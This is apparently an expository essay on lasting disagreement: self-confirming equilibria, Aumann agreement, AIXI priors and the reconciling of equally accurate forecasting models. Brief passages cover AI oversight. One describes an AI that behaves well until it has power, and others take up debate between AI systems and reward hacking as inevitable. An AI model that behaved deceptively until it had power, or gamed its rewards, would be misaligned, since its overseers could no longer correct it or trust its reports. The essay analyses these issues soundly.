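Under either explanation, X and Y are both 1 on 45% of mornings and both 0 on 45%, and each of the two possible mismatches occurs on 5%. Such records therefore give the engineers no evidence for one explanation over the other, however long they watch.

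The reasoners disagree about what would happen if someone switched the pump on by hand. If running the pump causes high pressure, switching it on makes high pressure 90% likely. If high pressure causes the pump to run, switching it on has no effect on the pressure, and the probability of high pressure stays at 50%.

The engineers can settle this by switching the pump on by hand on ten randomly chosen mornings. If the pump raises the pressure, they will typically see high pressure on nine of the ten, a result that multiplies the odds of that explanation by about 40. A more detailed record might also help, for instance by showing whether the pump or the pressure changes first. But a third factor, such as demand elsewhere in the factory, could start the pump and then raise the pressure, so the order of events doesn't prove that one causes the other.

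### Beliefs that nobody's actions contradict

Disagreements about untried actions can also last when people are trying to predict each other. Suppose Carla and Dev own a business together, and the partnership is worth 1 to each of them. Either can sue to end it. A judge would then award the whole business, worth 3, to one of them and nothing to the other, regardless of who sued. Carla is sure the judge would favor Dev, and Dev is sure the judge would favor Carla. Neither sues, and every year both correctly predict that the partnership will continue.

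If Carla and Dev agreed about how the judge would rule, the partnership would end. Let q be their shared probability that the judge would favor Carla. Carla gains by suing if 3q > 1, which means q > 1/3. Dev gains by suing if 3(1 − q) > 1, which means q < 2/3. Every value of q meets at least one of these conditions, so one of them would sue. Their disagreement keeps both from suing, so the judge never rules.

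This is an example of a self-confirming equilibrium, which Fudenberg and Levine (1993) define in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. Each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. They can be wrong about what would happen if someone made a move that nobody makes. In a Nash equilibrium, each strategy is a best response to the others' actual strategies, including how they would respond to such moves. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) explain that a self-confirming equilibrium requires players' beliefs to match only how often each outcome of the game occurs.

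Kalai and Lehrer developed a closely related idea for games that the same players repeat indefinitely. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) has a result similar to the Blackwell–Dubins theorem: players whose beliefs are compatible with the others' strategies eventually predict accurately how the game will actually go. *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games* describes players who respond optimally to their beliefs and whose beliefs exactly predict the play that takes place. For these players, further evidence "can only reinforce the beliefs", even if some of them are false.

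They also prove that if all players can see each other's moves, players in a subjective equilibrium behave approximately as they would in a Nash equilibrium. For example, suppose the judge knew who had sued and always ruled against that person. Carla and Dev would then both be right to fear going to court, and staying together would be a Nash equilibrium. Someone who watched only the partnership couldn't tell whether their fears were justified.

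Knowing what other people want can rule out some of these mistaken beliefs. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine propose a stricter version of self-confirming equilibrium in which players use information about each other's payoffs to predict responses to moves that nobody has made. If Carla and Dev both knew that the judge wanted to avoid a successful appeal, and that the law favored Carla, they would expect the same ruling. A well-tested theory of soil and concrete could similarly rule out mistaken beliefs about the project's foundations. However, it can be hard to specify when such disagreements must disappear. Fudenberg and Levine claimed that a self-confirming equilibrium has the same outcome as a Nash equilibrium under certain conditions, but *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) disproved this with a counterexample.

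Governments face the same problem with policies they have never tried. The economist Robert Lucas warned that relationships in past data may not hold after a government changes its policy, because people may change their behavior too. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) traces both this problem and self-confirming equilibrium to false beliefs about what would happen if people acted differently, but finds that these beliefs have different effects in the two cases. A government that wrongly expects a new policy to succeed may try it and discover the mistake, but one that wrongly expects the policy to fail may never try it and so never find out.

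### How pessimism prevents its own correction

Even someone acting alone can get stuck in this way. In *Subjective Games and Equilibria*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) apply their idea to the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts.

Suppose a familiar machine pays out on 50% of plays, and nobody has tried a new one. An optimist with a Beta(3, 1) prior expects the new machine to pay out on 75% of plays, and a pessimist with a Beta(1, 3) prior expects 25%. Both care only about winning the next play. If the new machine pays out on 30% of plays, the optimist will soon find this out and return to the familiar one. But if it pays out on 70%, the pessimist will never learn this from their own plays, because they will always choose the familiar machine.

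Sharing evidence would help, because the pessimist could watch the optimist play. Patience would help too, since someone who expects to play thousands of times has more to gain from trying the new machine. But neither helps if people have to make one choice together and the cautious view prevails, or if the pessimist expects trying the machine to do permanent harm.

The prospect of permanent harm also makes the theoretical agent AIXI follow almost any chosen policy under Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, one of the priors mentioned earlier. For some small number ε, this prior gives a weight of 1/(1 + ε) to a world they call hell, which behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but gives it a reward of 0 forever if it ever deviates. The remaining weight, ε/(1 + ε), goes to an ordinary universal prior.

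While AIXI follows the policy, hell and the ordinary prior give the same probabilities to everything it observes, so its belief in hell never changes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the expected reward from departing is at most ε/(1 + ε). For example, if ε is 0.05, AIXI gives hell about a 95% probability and values any departure at less than 0.048. It will therefore follow the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.05, even if another action would earn 1. Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that such a prior can keep AIXI on any arm of a bandit that has a positive expected reward.

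This prior is deliberately extreme, but people can also hold beliefs that discourage the only test that could correct them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends Thompson sampling as a remedy. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current credences, and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent that gave hell a 95% probability would act on other hypotheses about one time in 20, and could then discover that departing from the policy was harmless. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* suggests a learning phase in which a human operator forces the agent to try different actions.

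Both remedies are useful when people or agents can recover from a bad experiment. If hell is real, Thompson sampling will eventually lead the agent into it. A human operator would need to know which actions were safe to force the agent to take, and that may be what the reasoners disagree about.

### An irreversible choice

Suppose two people have to choose between a safe option that pays 1 and a new option that pays 3 if it is harmless and −50 if it is harmful. They can't reverse the choice. If p is the probability of harm, the expected value of the new option is

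3 × (1 − p) − 50 × p = 3 − 53p.

This equals 1 when p is 2/53, so the decision threshold is about 3.8%. One person puts the probability of harm at 1%, which gives the new option an expected value of about 2.5. The other puts it at 10%, which gives −2.3. Going ahead is therefore right only on the first estimate.

Suppose people have chosen the safe option 1,000 times, and it has always paid 1. Both reasoners would have predicted this record perfectly. The record is equally probable whether the new option is harmful or harmless, so their credences stay at 1% and 10%.

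The person who puts the chance of harm at 10% might agree to try the new option if they could reverse a bad choice and expected to face the same one repeatedly. If the option were harmful, trying it once and then going back would leave them 51 worse off than the safe option, an expected loss of 5.1. If it were harmless, they would gain 2 each time they used it, an expected gain of 1.8 per round. The trial would therefore be worthwhile if they had at least three rounds. But if a harmful result meant losing 50 in every later round as well, the threshold would stay at 3.8% however many rounds there were.

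They might instead be able to pay for a safe test that reveals whether the new option is harmful. For the person who puts the chance of harm at 10%, the test would raise the expected value of the decision from 1 to 2.8, so it would be worth up to 1.8. For the person who puts it at 1%, the test would raise the expected value from 2.47 to 2.98, so it would be worth only about 0.5. If the test cost 0.3, both would want it. If it cost 1, the first person would still want it, but the second would prefer to try the new option without testing it.

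### Searching for the earliest disagreement

LessWrong users discussed a version of this problem in 2025, in the comments on *The Problem*, an essay by members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that warns of human extinction from AI. One commenter, Roko, argued that competition between many AI-based firms would prevent any one from taking over. Another doubted that people could keep much smarter AIs honest by having them check each other. Two AIs might make conflicting claims based on vast experience and reflection, and be unable to justify them in any other way. If the AIs agreed on everything people could check, how could people decide which to trust?

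One commenter replied that people could look for the date when the AIs' predictions start to differ. If the predictions match today but differ at some future date, people can ask about a date halfway between. If the AIs agree about that date, the split comes later, and if they don't, it comes earlier. Repeating this narrows down the time of the split. The other commenter responded that the AIs might agree about everything people could check within three months but disagree about the consequences of actions in five years.

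Five years contain about 1,826 days, so finding a single day takes at most 11 rounds of halving. To be sure of finding the earliest split, people should ask each AI to forecast everything they would observe up to a given date, rather than on that date alone. The total variation distance between two such forecasts can't shrink as the period gets longer, whereas forecasts for single days could differ, agree and then differ again. People also need to ask what would happen if they took the disputed action, and the AIs need to answer honestly.

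If the search finds a disagreement that can be tested before the decision becomes irreversible, it can settle the decision. Suppose A and B disagree about how the foundations would respond to a week of heavy loading, which engineers can try before the project starts. Both accept that 95% of safe foundations would pass this test, but only 5% of dangerous ones. A pass would lower A's credence in danger from 14% to just under 0.9%, and a failure would raise B's from 0.8% to about 13%. With a threshold of 1%, both would advise going ahead after a pass and not going ahead after a failure.

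The disagreement is harder to settle when A's and B's predictions diverge late, because knowing when they diverge doesn't provide the evidence any sooner. If the predictions differ only in the fifth year after the project starts, waiting five years without starting it won't show which is right. Engineers can sometimes speed up a process, for example by loading a material thousands of times in a month to imitate years of use, but this helps only if A and B agree that the faster process resembles the slow one.

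The disagreement may also lack a clear starting point. Suppose A spreads the 14% chance of disaster evenly over 60 months, and B does the same with the 0.8% chance. Their forecasts already differ in the first month, but by only about 0.2 percentage points. After a year without a disaster, A would still put the chance of one in the remaining four years at 11.5%. A's estimate for the time remaining wouldn't fall below 1% until the 57th month. *Debate update* describes a similar difficulty when two AI systems debate a long argument before a human judge. Even if the argument is dishonest, almost every step the judge checks may be correct, so checking a few steps doesn't reveal whether the whole argument is sound.

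Sometimes no safe test resembles the real action closely enough. Another discussion under *The Problem* compared advanced AI to a dragon that would grow strong enough to destroy a city. Its owners could learn from handling it while it was small, but they would have to rely on those lessons still applying once it was dangerous. A commenter called Buck replied that a difference between the test and the real situation doesn't show that the test will mislead, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Buck agreed that an AI working against its developers would be a particular concern, because it might behave well until it had the power to act.

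Buck is right that the details of the difference matter. Car manufacturers can crash nearly exact copies of the cars they sell, while satellite engineers can test parts in a vacuum chamber but can't remove gravity. For A and B, the value of a small pilot project depends on how often the pilot would succeed even if the full-scale project were dangerous. If that would happen 90% of the time, and pilots of safe projects always succeed, a success would lower A's credence that the project is dangerous only from 14% to about 13%.

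Another reply in the exchange about the two AIs was that AIs will develop track records and reputations, and that people can eventually check most claims with some effort. This is a good reason to keep records of long-term forecasts, which could help with later decisions even if the results come too late for the current one. But people can score a forecast of an action's effects only if someone takes that action.

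## Does exchanging opinions lead to agreement?

A and B can compare their credences before anyone decides whether to start the project. When B hears that A puts the danger at 14%, B has some reason to wonder what A knows. Under certain conditions, two reasoners who know each other's credences can't go on disagreeing.

### Aumann's theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) proves that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if the two people have received different information.

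Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. A public announcement can create common knowledge, because everyone present hears it and sees the others hear it. Emails that may get lost can't create it because, as Liang explains, the sender needs a confirmation, the recipient then needs to know that the confirmation arrived, and whoever sends each further message can't be sure that it arrived either.

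In Aumann's proof, each person's information divides the possible states of the world into groups. People know which of their groups contains the true state, but they can't tell the states within it apart. Let S be the set containing the true state, every state that either person considers possible there, every state that either would consider possible in those states, and so on. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state in S.

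S is made up of whole groups belonging to the first person. If that person's credence is common knowledge, it must have the same value, q1, in each of these groups. The probability of the event given S is a weighted average of these credences, so it also equals q1. By the same reasoning, it equals the second person's credence, q2. Both people calculate this probability from the same prior, so q1 = q2.

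People can know each other's credences and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states and an event that happens in states 1 and 4. Suppose Ann can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Ben can tell only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. If the true state is 1, Ann's credence is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3, and each knows the other's. But Ben can't rule out state 3, where Ann wouldn't know whether his credence was 1/3 or 1, so he doesn't know that she knows his credence.

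Announcing the credences ends this disagreement. If the state were 3, Ann could rule out state 4 after hearing Ben say 1/3, and she would answer 0. She answers 1/2 instead, so Ben rules out state 3 and moves to 1/2 as well.

### How a conversation reaches agreement

In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Heracles Polemarchakis proved that people with a common prior will eventually agree if they keep announcing their credences and updating on what they hear, provided the number of possible states is finite.

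Liang illustrates the result with nine equally likely states. The event happens in states 3 and 4, and the true state is 1. Ann's groups are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, and Ben's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. Ann knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, so she announces a probability of 1/3. Ben knows it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he announces 1/2.

At first, neither learns anything, so they both repeat their credences. Ann's credence of 1/3 rules out {7, 8, 9}, where she would have said 0, but Ben already knew that the state was no higher than 4. Ben's credence of 1/2 shows that his group is {1, 2, 3, 4}, which Ann already knew.

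Ben can infer from Ann's repetition that the state is not 4. If it were, Ann would have started with {4, 5, 6}, learned from Ben's 1/2 that the state was exactly 4, and changed her credence to 1. Ben therefore moves to 1/3. They now agree, and further announcements change nothing. If their decision threshold were 40%, they would have started on opposite sides of it and finished on the same side, without discussing their evidence.

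The conversation takes fewer steps than the number of groups, which is six here, but it can be long if people's information is detailed. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, show that almost any finite series of announcements could come from two rational people with a common prior. They might repeat two different credences for any number of rounds before agreeing, or agree on 1/4 several times and then both move to 3/4. The only restriction is that if one person announces 0 or 1, the other must agree immediately. A long argument therefore doesn't prove that the participants are irrational or that their priors differ.

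### How long agreement takes

Exact agreement can require two people to exchange everything they know, but approximate agreement is much easier. Aaronson proves that two people with a common prior will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

1 / (δ × ε²)

messages. For example, 64 messages are enough to agree within 25 percentage points with a probability of at least 75%. Agreeing within 10 points with a probability of 90% takes at most 1,000. These limits are the same however much the two people know.

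The proof tracks the average squared credence across all the states that might be true. After hearing the speaker's credence, the listener has at least as much information about the event as that credence conveys. The listener's average squared credence is therefore higher than the speaker's by the average squared difference between their credences. As long as the chance that their credences differ by more than ε is at least δ, each message raises the average by more than δ × ε². The average can't exceed 1, so the number of such messages is limited.

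The messages can also be simple. Ann and Ben could imagine an onlooker who hears the whole conversation but has no private information. Each would then say only whether their own credence is well above, well below or close to the onlooker's. Each message takes two bits, and the limit on the number of messages rises by a constant factor (about 3,000 in Aaronson's proof, though he didn't try to minimise it).

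A low decision threshold requires much closer agreement. Credences of 0.8% and 10.8% are within 10 points of each other, but with a threshold of 1% they lead to opposite decisions about the project. At most 200,000 messages are needed to guarantee a 95% probability of agreement within one point, and even then the two credences could fall on either side of the threshold. The number actually needed may be far smaller. Aaronson describes cases in which announcing credences takes almost 1/ε² messages but a different method takes only two.

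The probability of agreement in this theorem comes from the shared prior, so it describes what the two people expect. Aaronson also shows how much their expectations differ from those of most people in an argument. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Ann tells him she thinks the chance is 90%. Ann should expect Ben's new credence to average 90%, rather than the 10% or 15% he might offer out of politeness.

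The limit applies to the number of messages, not the work of interpreting them. After every announcement, the listener has to calculate which observations could have led the speaker to say that, given everything said before. Aaronson describes a procedure that people with limited computing power could use to imitate this reasoning almost perfectly. The number of steps doesn't depend on how much they know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even when ε and δ are both 1/2, the estimate is more than 2^36,864 steps, a number with about 11,000 digits. Aaronson expects that better procedures exist, and that people who can easily imagine situations consistent with the conversation so far would need fewer steps.

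The LessWrong post *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a review of the 1982 paper of the same name, points out that someone who hears a credence of 70% may have no idea what evidence would produce it. The reviewer concludes that people usually need to share their observations and analysis as well as their credences.

### Agreeing on a poor answer

People can agree and still be wrong. If the true state in the nine-state example had been 3, Ann and Ben would have made the same announcements and settled on 1/3, the best credence their combined information allowed, even though the event had happened.

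People can also agree without using all their information. In an example from the LessWrong review, two people each roll a fair die in private and consider whether the numbers match. Both give this a probability of 1/6 whatever they rolled, so they learn nothing from announcing their credences, though telling each other the numbers would settle the question. Such cases are rare, because if the dice were even slightly uneven, each roll would lead to a slightly different credence and the announcement would reveal the number. But people would have to state their credences very precisely for this to work.

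Talking can also help people who already agree. Suppose a coin is equally likely to land heads 90% or 10% of the time, and someone flips it twice. Ann and Ben each see one of the flips, chosen at random, and don't know whether they saw the same one. If both see heads, both are 90% sure that the coin favors heads. When they hear each other's credence, they move to about 94%, since they may have seen different flips. If they also said which flip they saw, they would stay at 90% if it was the same flip and move to about 99% if it wasn't.

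*From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2013) identifies a condition under which an agreed credence reflects everyone's information. The condition is that there are two equally likely states, and that people's private signals are independent given the true state. If people then agree on a credence, by whatever process, it is the one they would have reached by sharing all their signals. Their chance of choosing the wrong action shrinks exponentially as the group grows. The dice don't meet the condition, because if the numbers match, each roll determines the other. Two AI advisers trained on much of the same text may not meet it either.

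Agreeing only on what to do provides a weaker guarantee of being right. Mossel and colleagues explain that a small group can sometimes dominate everyone else's choices, so even a very large population settles on the wrong action. If private signals are sometimes strong enough to make a person almost certain, this can't keep happening as the population grows.

### When the theorem doesn't apply

A and B don't have a common prior. They have read the same report, and their credences of 14% and 0.8% can be common knowledge between them. B learns nothing about the foundations from A's 14%, because B can already calculate that a prior of 2% gives that answer. Aumann similarly says that methods for reconciling opinions make sense for exchanging information but not for removing innate differences in priors. Talking would therefore help A and B only if it gave one of them a reason to change their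 prior, such as Hanson's argument about where priors come from.

Aumann acknowledges that people who respect each other often disagree, which might be evidence against common priors. Another possibility is that they suspect each other of systematic bias in interpreting the evidence. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, offers further explanations. Aumann's proof requires common knowledge of four things:

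- which prior the people share
- that they update on their evidence by Bayes' rule
- that anyone who knows something knows that they know it
- that they update only on true information

Lederman shows that weakening any one of these requirements allows people with a common prior to disagree, even when their credences are common knowledge. They can disagree even if all four requirements hold, as long as the requirements aren't all common knowledge.

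We can see how this happens by changing Aumann's four-state example. Suppose there are five states, with shared prior probabilities of 20%, 20%, 20%, 30% and 10%, and the event happens in states 1 and 4. Ann's groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}, so her credence is 1/2 in every state. Ben's groups are {1, 2, 3}, where his credence is 1/3, and {4, 5}, where the shared prior would give him 3/4. But suppose that in states 4 and 5 he would have had a different prior, which also leads to 1/3.

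It is then common knowledge that Ann's credence is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3. If the true state is 1, they have the same prior and both know it. They still disagree because Ben can't rule out state 3, in which Ann would be unsure whether he shared her prior.

Lederman argues that the usual case for common priors doesn't justify the stronger assumption. If rational people with the same evidence must have the same beliefs, then they share a prior, but they don't necessarily know what it is. This is a good reason not to treat public disagreement between scientists as proof that their priors differ, though it doesn't show how often such disagreements arise because scientists don't know what prior they share.

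*Learning under Diverse World Views* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2019) studies people who use different incomplete models. Each person's beliefs fit the data on everything that person considers relevant, but people differ on what is relevant.

One of their examples includes two fair coins and an event that happens if the first lands heads and the second lands tails. Suppose Ann sees only the first coin and her model leaves out the second, while Ben sees only the second and his model leaves out the first. Both coins land tails. Ann gives the event a probability of 0, because it never happens when the first coin lands tails. Ben gives it 1/2, because it happens half the time when the second coin lands tails.

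If Ann and Ben had a common prior and a common model, Ben would have to accept Ann's certainty immediately. Here, her announcement tells him only how the first coin landed, which he considers irrelevant, so his credence stays at 1/2. Their credences still differ even though they are common knowledge. A and B could disagree in a similar way if A looked only at soil samples, B looked only at the builders' record, and each thought the other's evidence had no bearing on the foundations.

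Mailath and Samuelson show that people with different models agree if they all receive the same information and consider all of it relevant. People with different priors, by contrast, can still disagree after any finite amount of shared information. When models differ, discussing which evidence matters may therefore be more useful than continuing to exchange credences.

### Agreement between people and AI systems

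*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) extends Aaronson's approach to groups of people and AI systems. There are N participants and M objectives, such as honesty or privacy, each of which gives every possible state a score from 0 to 1. The participants need to agree on the expected score for every objective to within ε, with high probability. How each participant's information groups the states must be common knowledge, but the participants don't need a common prior. For the main results, Nayebi also assumes that everyone is fully rational, has unlimited computing power and reports honestly.

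Even under these conditions, some combinations of objectives and priors require the participants to exchange a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

M × N² × log(1/ε).

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and going from 2 participants to 20 multiplies it by 100. Nayebi concludes that people can't expect AI systems to agree with them about every human value and should choose a short list of objectives.

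The minimum amount of communication is higher for some types of conversation. Nayebi considers participants who first construct a common prior in a particular way, using messages in which each bit changes the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a fixed factor. In the worst case, log(1/ε) in the formula becomes D × ν + log(1/ε), where D is the number of possible states and ν measures how far apart the priors are. If an objective depends on 30 yes-or-no facts, D is about a billion, so a small difference between priors could require an enormous amount of communication.

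These results describe how the worst case grows, so they don't show how long any particular conversation would take. The general minimum is tiny for two advisers and one proposition. But in Nayebi's method for reaching agreement, participants exchange messages that reveal private information until a common prior can explain everyone's credences, and then they all adopt that prior. It is hard to see how this would help A and B. Neither has any private information to reveal, so at least one of them would have to give up their prior.

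Nayebi also finds that when AI systems learn from a limited number of samples, those samples include too few of the rare states in which mistakes are very harmful. This makes some reward hacking inevitable, where a system scores well without doing what people wanted. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the cases that matter most for safety. This fits the earlier finding that a good average is weak evidence of good performance on a small set of questions.

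### Do language models have opinions to exchange?

Konigsberg argues in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* that Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to language models. They may seem to suit it better than people do, because they train on overlapping data and each can read everything the others write in a debate. But a model's closest equivalent to a prior is its internal weights, which differ between models even when the training data are the same. Models may also give contradictory answers to different phrasings of the same question.

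Konigsberg's main objection is that language models don't have beliefs of the kind the theorem requires. They assign probabilities to sequences of words rather than to states of the world. A model may write that rain is 70% likely because those words are a likely continuation of the prompt, without assigning rain a probability of 0.7. Two copies of a model with the same prompt also have the same information, so any difference between their answers comes from random sampling. Konigsberg calls such differences "pseudo-disagreement" and argues that they provide no evidence about the question, even when they occur between different models.

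This is convincing for two copies of one model with the same prompt, but less so for different models, because one model's training data may include relevant facts that the other's lacks. Agents that read different files or use different tools can also have private information in the ordinary sense. An answer can be evidence whether or not it reflects a belief. If a model's answer of "dangerous" had the same error rates as the inspection's warning, it would be equally strong evidence.

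Researchers therefore have to measure whether a discussion between models produces useful information, and neither greater agreement nor a better average Brier score is enough to show that it does. Suppose one model gives an event a probability of 20%, another gives it 60%, and after a discussion both say 40%. By the midpoint identity given earlier, their average Brier score falls by 0.04 whether or not the event happens. It would fall by the same amount if the models had ignored each other's arguments and just averaged their forecasts. To show that the models learned something from each other, researchers would have to find that the final answers were more accurate than the plain average of the first ones.

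## Can data decide between two equally accurate models?

Reasoners who have exchanged opinions and still disagree can check their forecasts against what happened. If one has been less accurate, people have a reason to follow the other. But two models can be about equally accurate and still give different predictions for the same case, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. For example, whether a prisoner gets parole might depend on which of several equally accurate risk models the prison service happened to choose.

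Lockfisch and colleagues point out that predictive multiplicity concerns whether an equally good model would have given a different prediction, not whether the prediction is correct. They also describe a rule of thumb that two models differing only in the randomness of their training disagree about as often as each is wrong. Two such models with 90% accuracy would disagree on about 10% of cases, half the maximum possible 20%.

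### The probability of a single case

Suppose one model gives Alice a 20% chance of dying in the next year and another gives her 60%. Whether she dies or survives, the outcome won't show which probability was right. People can measure how often others like her died in the past, but the answer depends on which group they choose, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem. If they define the group using everything they know about Alice, she is its only member.

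In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein use the models' disagreement itself to choose the groups. Their procedure, Reconcile, applies to two models whose users accept the same data. The users first choose how large a gap between forecasts matters, ε, and what share of cases they are willing to leave unresolved, α. They then repeat these steps:

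1. Find the cases on which the models differ by more than ε. Stop if these are less than a share α of all cases.
2. Split them into cases where the first model's forecast is higher and cases where the second model's is higher.
3. In each group, compare the average outcome with each model's average forecast.
4. Pick the model and group with the largest error, measured as the squared difference between those averages times the group's share of all cases.
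5. Add the difference (slightly rounded) to all of that model's forecasts in that group.

For example, suppose engineers have records of 1,000 pumps and two models that forecast whether each would fail within a year:

| Pumps | Model 1 | Model 2 | Actually failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 in ordinary use | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 in salt water | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| 100 running hot | 20% | 60% | 50% |

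Both models have a Brier score of 0.132. Let ε be five percentage points and α be 5%. Model 2 is 30 points too low for the salt-water pumps, and Model 1 is 30 points too low for the hot ones. The first two rounds raise those forecasts to 50%. The models still differ by 10 points on both groups, so two more rounds lower the other model's forecast for each group from 60% to 50%. After four rounds the models agree about every pump, and both Brier scores have fallen to 0.122.

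### Why the procedure has to end

If a model's forecasts for a group are too low by d on average, adding d to each forecast lowers the group's average squared error by d² and the overall Brier score by d² times the group's share of all cases. For the pumps in the first round, the reduction in the overall score was 0.3² × 0.1 = 0.009.

Each round also has to make a minimum amount of progress. If the models differ by more than ε on at least a share α of cases, one of the two groups contains at least α/2 of them. The models' average forecasts for that group are more than ε apart, so at least one model is off by ε/2 or more. Correcting the largest error lowers a Brier score by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8, or half that after rounding. Brier scores can't go below zero, so the number of rounds is at most

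16 × (sum of the two initial Brier scores) / (α × ε²).

Two equally accurate models that disagree about many cases can't both be the best available. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein explain that such disagreement, called predictive multiplicity, persists when developers accept only models of one type, such as decision trees of limited depth, because a corrected model may not belong to that type.

The limit on rounds is very loose. For the pumps, the limit is about 34,000 rounds, but the procedure took four. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran Reconcile 4,517 times on pairs of simple models for tasks such as predicting income and reoffending. In each pair, the forecasts differed by more than 20 points on at least 5% of cases. The theoretical limit averaged about 2,800 rounds, but every run ended within seven, and the disagreement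 nearly always fell to zero.

When more than two models are reconciled, the result depends on the order. On an income dataset, Behzad and colleagues got a final squared error of 0.146 with one order and 0.155 with another. Two teams could start with the same models, reconcile them in different orders, and still disagree with each other until they reconciled their final models too.

Behzad and colleagues also prove that both reconciled models will be at most 4ε + 3α less accurate than the better original. At the settings they used, this bound is 0.95, which rules out almost nothing. Their experiments are better evidence. When they replaced more and more of the models in a set with random guesses, reconciling the set one model at a time still worked well as long as one good model remained.

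The procedure needs fresh data that neither model has trained on. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, 1/(α³ε²) cases are enough, however complicated the models are and however much they record about each case. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein consider this number remarkably small, since measuring one average for a group of size α already takes about 1/(αε²) cases. But for the models to agree within one percentage point (ε = 0.01) on 99% of cases (α = 0.01), the formula gives 10 billion. This is a worst-case guarantee, so real models may need far fewer. One set of records can also settle a very large number of challenges to the same model.

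### Agreement without truth

Reconcile makes the two models agree, but they may agree on the wrong probabilities. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein give the example of a place where it rains on half of all days. Each day might have a 50% chance of rain, or God might have chosen half the days at random before time began, making rain certain on those days and impossible on the others. The record of rainy days would look the same either way. If two forecasters both say 50% every day, Reconcile has nothing to correct. Only a third forecaster who predicted new days more accurately could show that they had missed something.

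The procedure also does not correct mistakes that both models make. If 20% of the ordinary pumps had failed, both models' forecasts of 10% would have been wrong, but Reconcile would not have changed them because the models agreed.

In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) used a modified version of Reconcile to reduce disagreement among 25 models on each of four datasets. The share of cases on which pairs of models differed by more than five points fell by 91% to nearly 100%, while the average gap between a forecast and the outcomes of the 30 most similar past cases fell by only 1% to 5%. They conclude that removing disagreement doesn't necessarily correct a bias the models share.

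The conclusion is right, but the paper's measure of bias is rough. It uses absolute error, which rewards forecasts close to 0 or 1 even when the outcome is uncertain. On all four datasets, simple majority voting improved the bias score more than any of the paper's own methods did, with little or no gain in accuracy.

### What about Kasey?

Suppose that after reconciliation, two models agree within one percentage point on 99% of people, and Kasey is in the other 1%. Why should their agreement about nearly everyone else satisfy Kasey?

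Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, who credit the question to Konstantin Genin, reply that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. But few people are in Kasey's position, so institutions can treat them differently, either by sending their cases to a panel of experts or by using the more favorable forecast. More data would also reduce the 1%, though never to zero.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, tested the benefit of the doubt on data from Catalan prisons. They built 78 scoring models of similar accuracy and applied them to 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two models gave the same answer for 91% of people. If models with 65% accuracy shared as few mistakes as possible, that figure would be about 54%, so these models mostly made the same mistakes. Even so, at least one model disagreed with the others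 about roughly 30% of people, most of them close to the decision threshold.

Singh and Castillo then gave each person the lowest risk score any model produced. Compared with single models they had trained on the same data, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly classed as high-risk from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Balanced accuracy, which gives the two groups equal weight, hardly changed (from 70.0% to 70.6%), so the policy mainly exchanged one type of mistake for another. Singh and Castillo defend this exchange on the legal principle that doubt should favor the defendant. They didn't try to reconcile the models first, although doing so might have left fewer disputed cases.

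These answers are less useful for A and B's project. Experts may find new evidence, but they may also split the same way A and B did. It is also unclear who should get the benefit of the doubt, since the builders would prefer B's estimate and people living nearby might prefer A's. Always using the higher estimate would mean cancelling any project that even one adviser put above the threshold.

More data may not help either. A and B differ on one question in 10,000, so Reconcile stops immediately unless α is 0.01% or less. With an α that small, the group to check would contain only the project, whose outcome is still unknown. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein prove that reconciled models give similar average forecasts for any large group. The averages differ by at most ε + α/s, where s is the group's share of all cases. If ε is one point and α is 1%, the limit is 11 points for a group containing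 a tenth of all cases. For a group containing 1%, it is 101 points, which is more than two averages can differ.

Suppose instead that A and B had also disagreed about 500 completed projects out of 10,000. A's forecasts for these averaged 14%, B's averaged 0.8%, and 2% turned out to be dangerous. With ε at five points and α at 5%, Reconcile would lower A's forecasts for them by 12 points. The same correction would lower A's forecast for the new project from 14% to 2%. But Reconcile groups cases by how the forecasts differ, so the 500 projects might include bridges, tunnels and dams that have little in common with the new one. Whether A should accept the correction depends on how similar those projects are to the new one, which is the reference class problem again.

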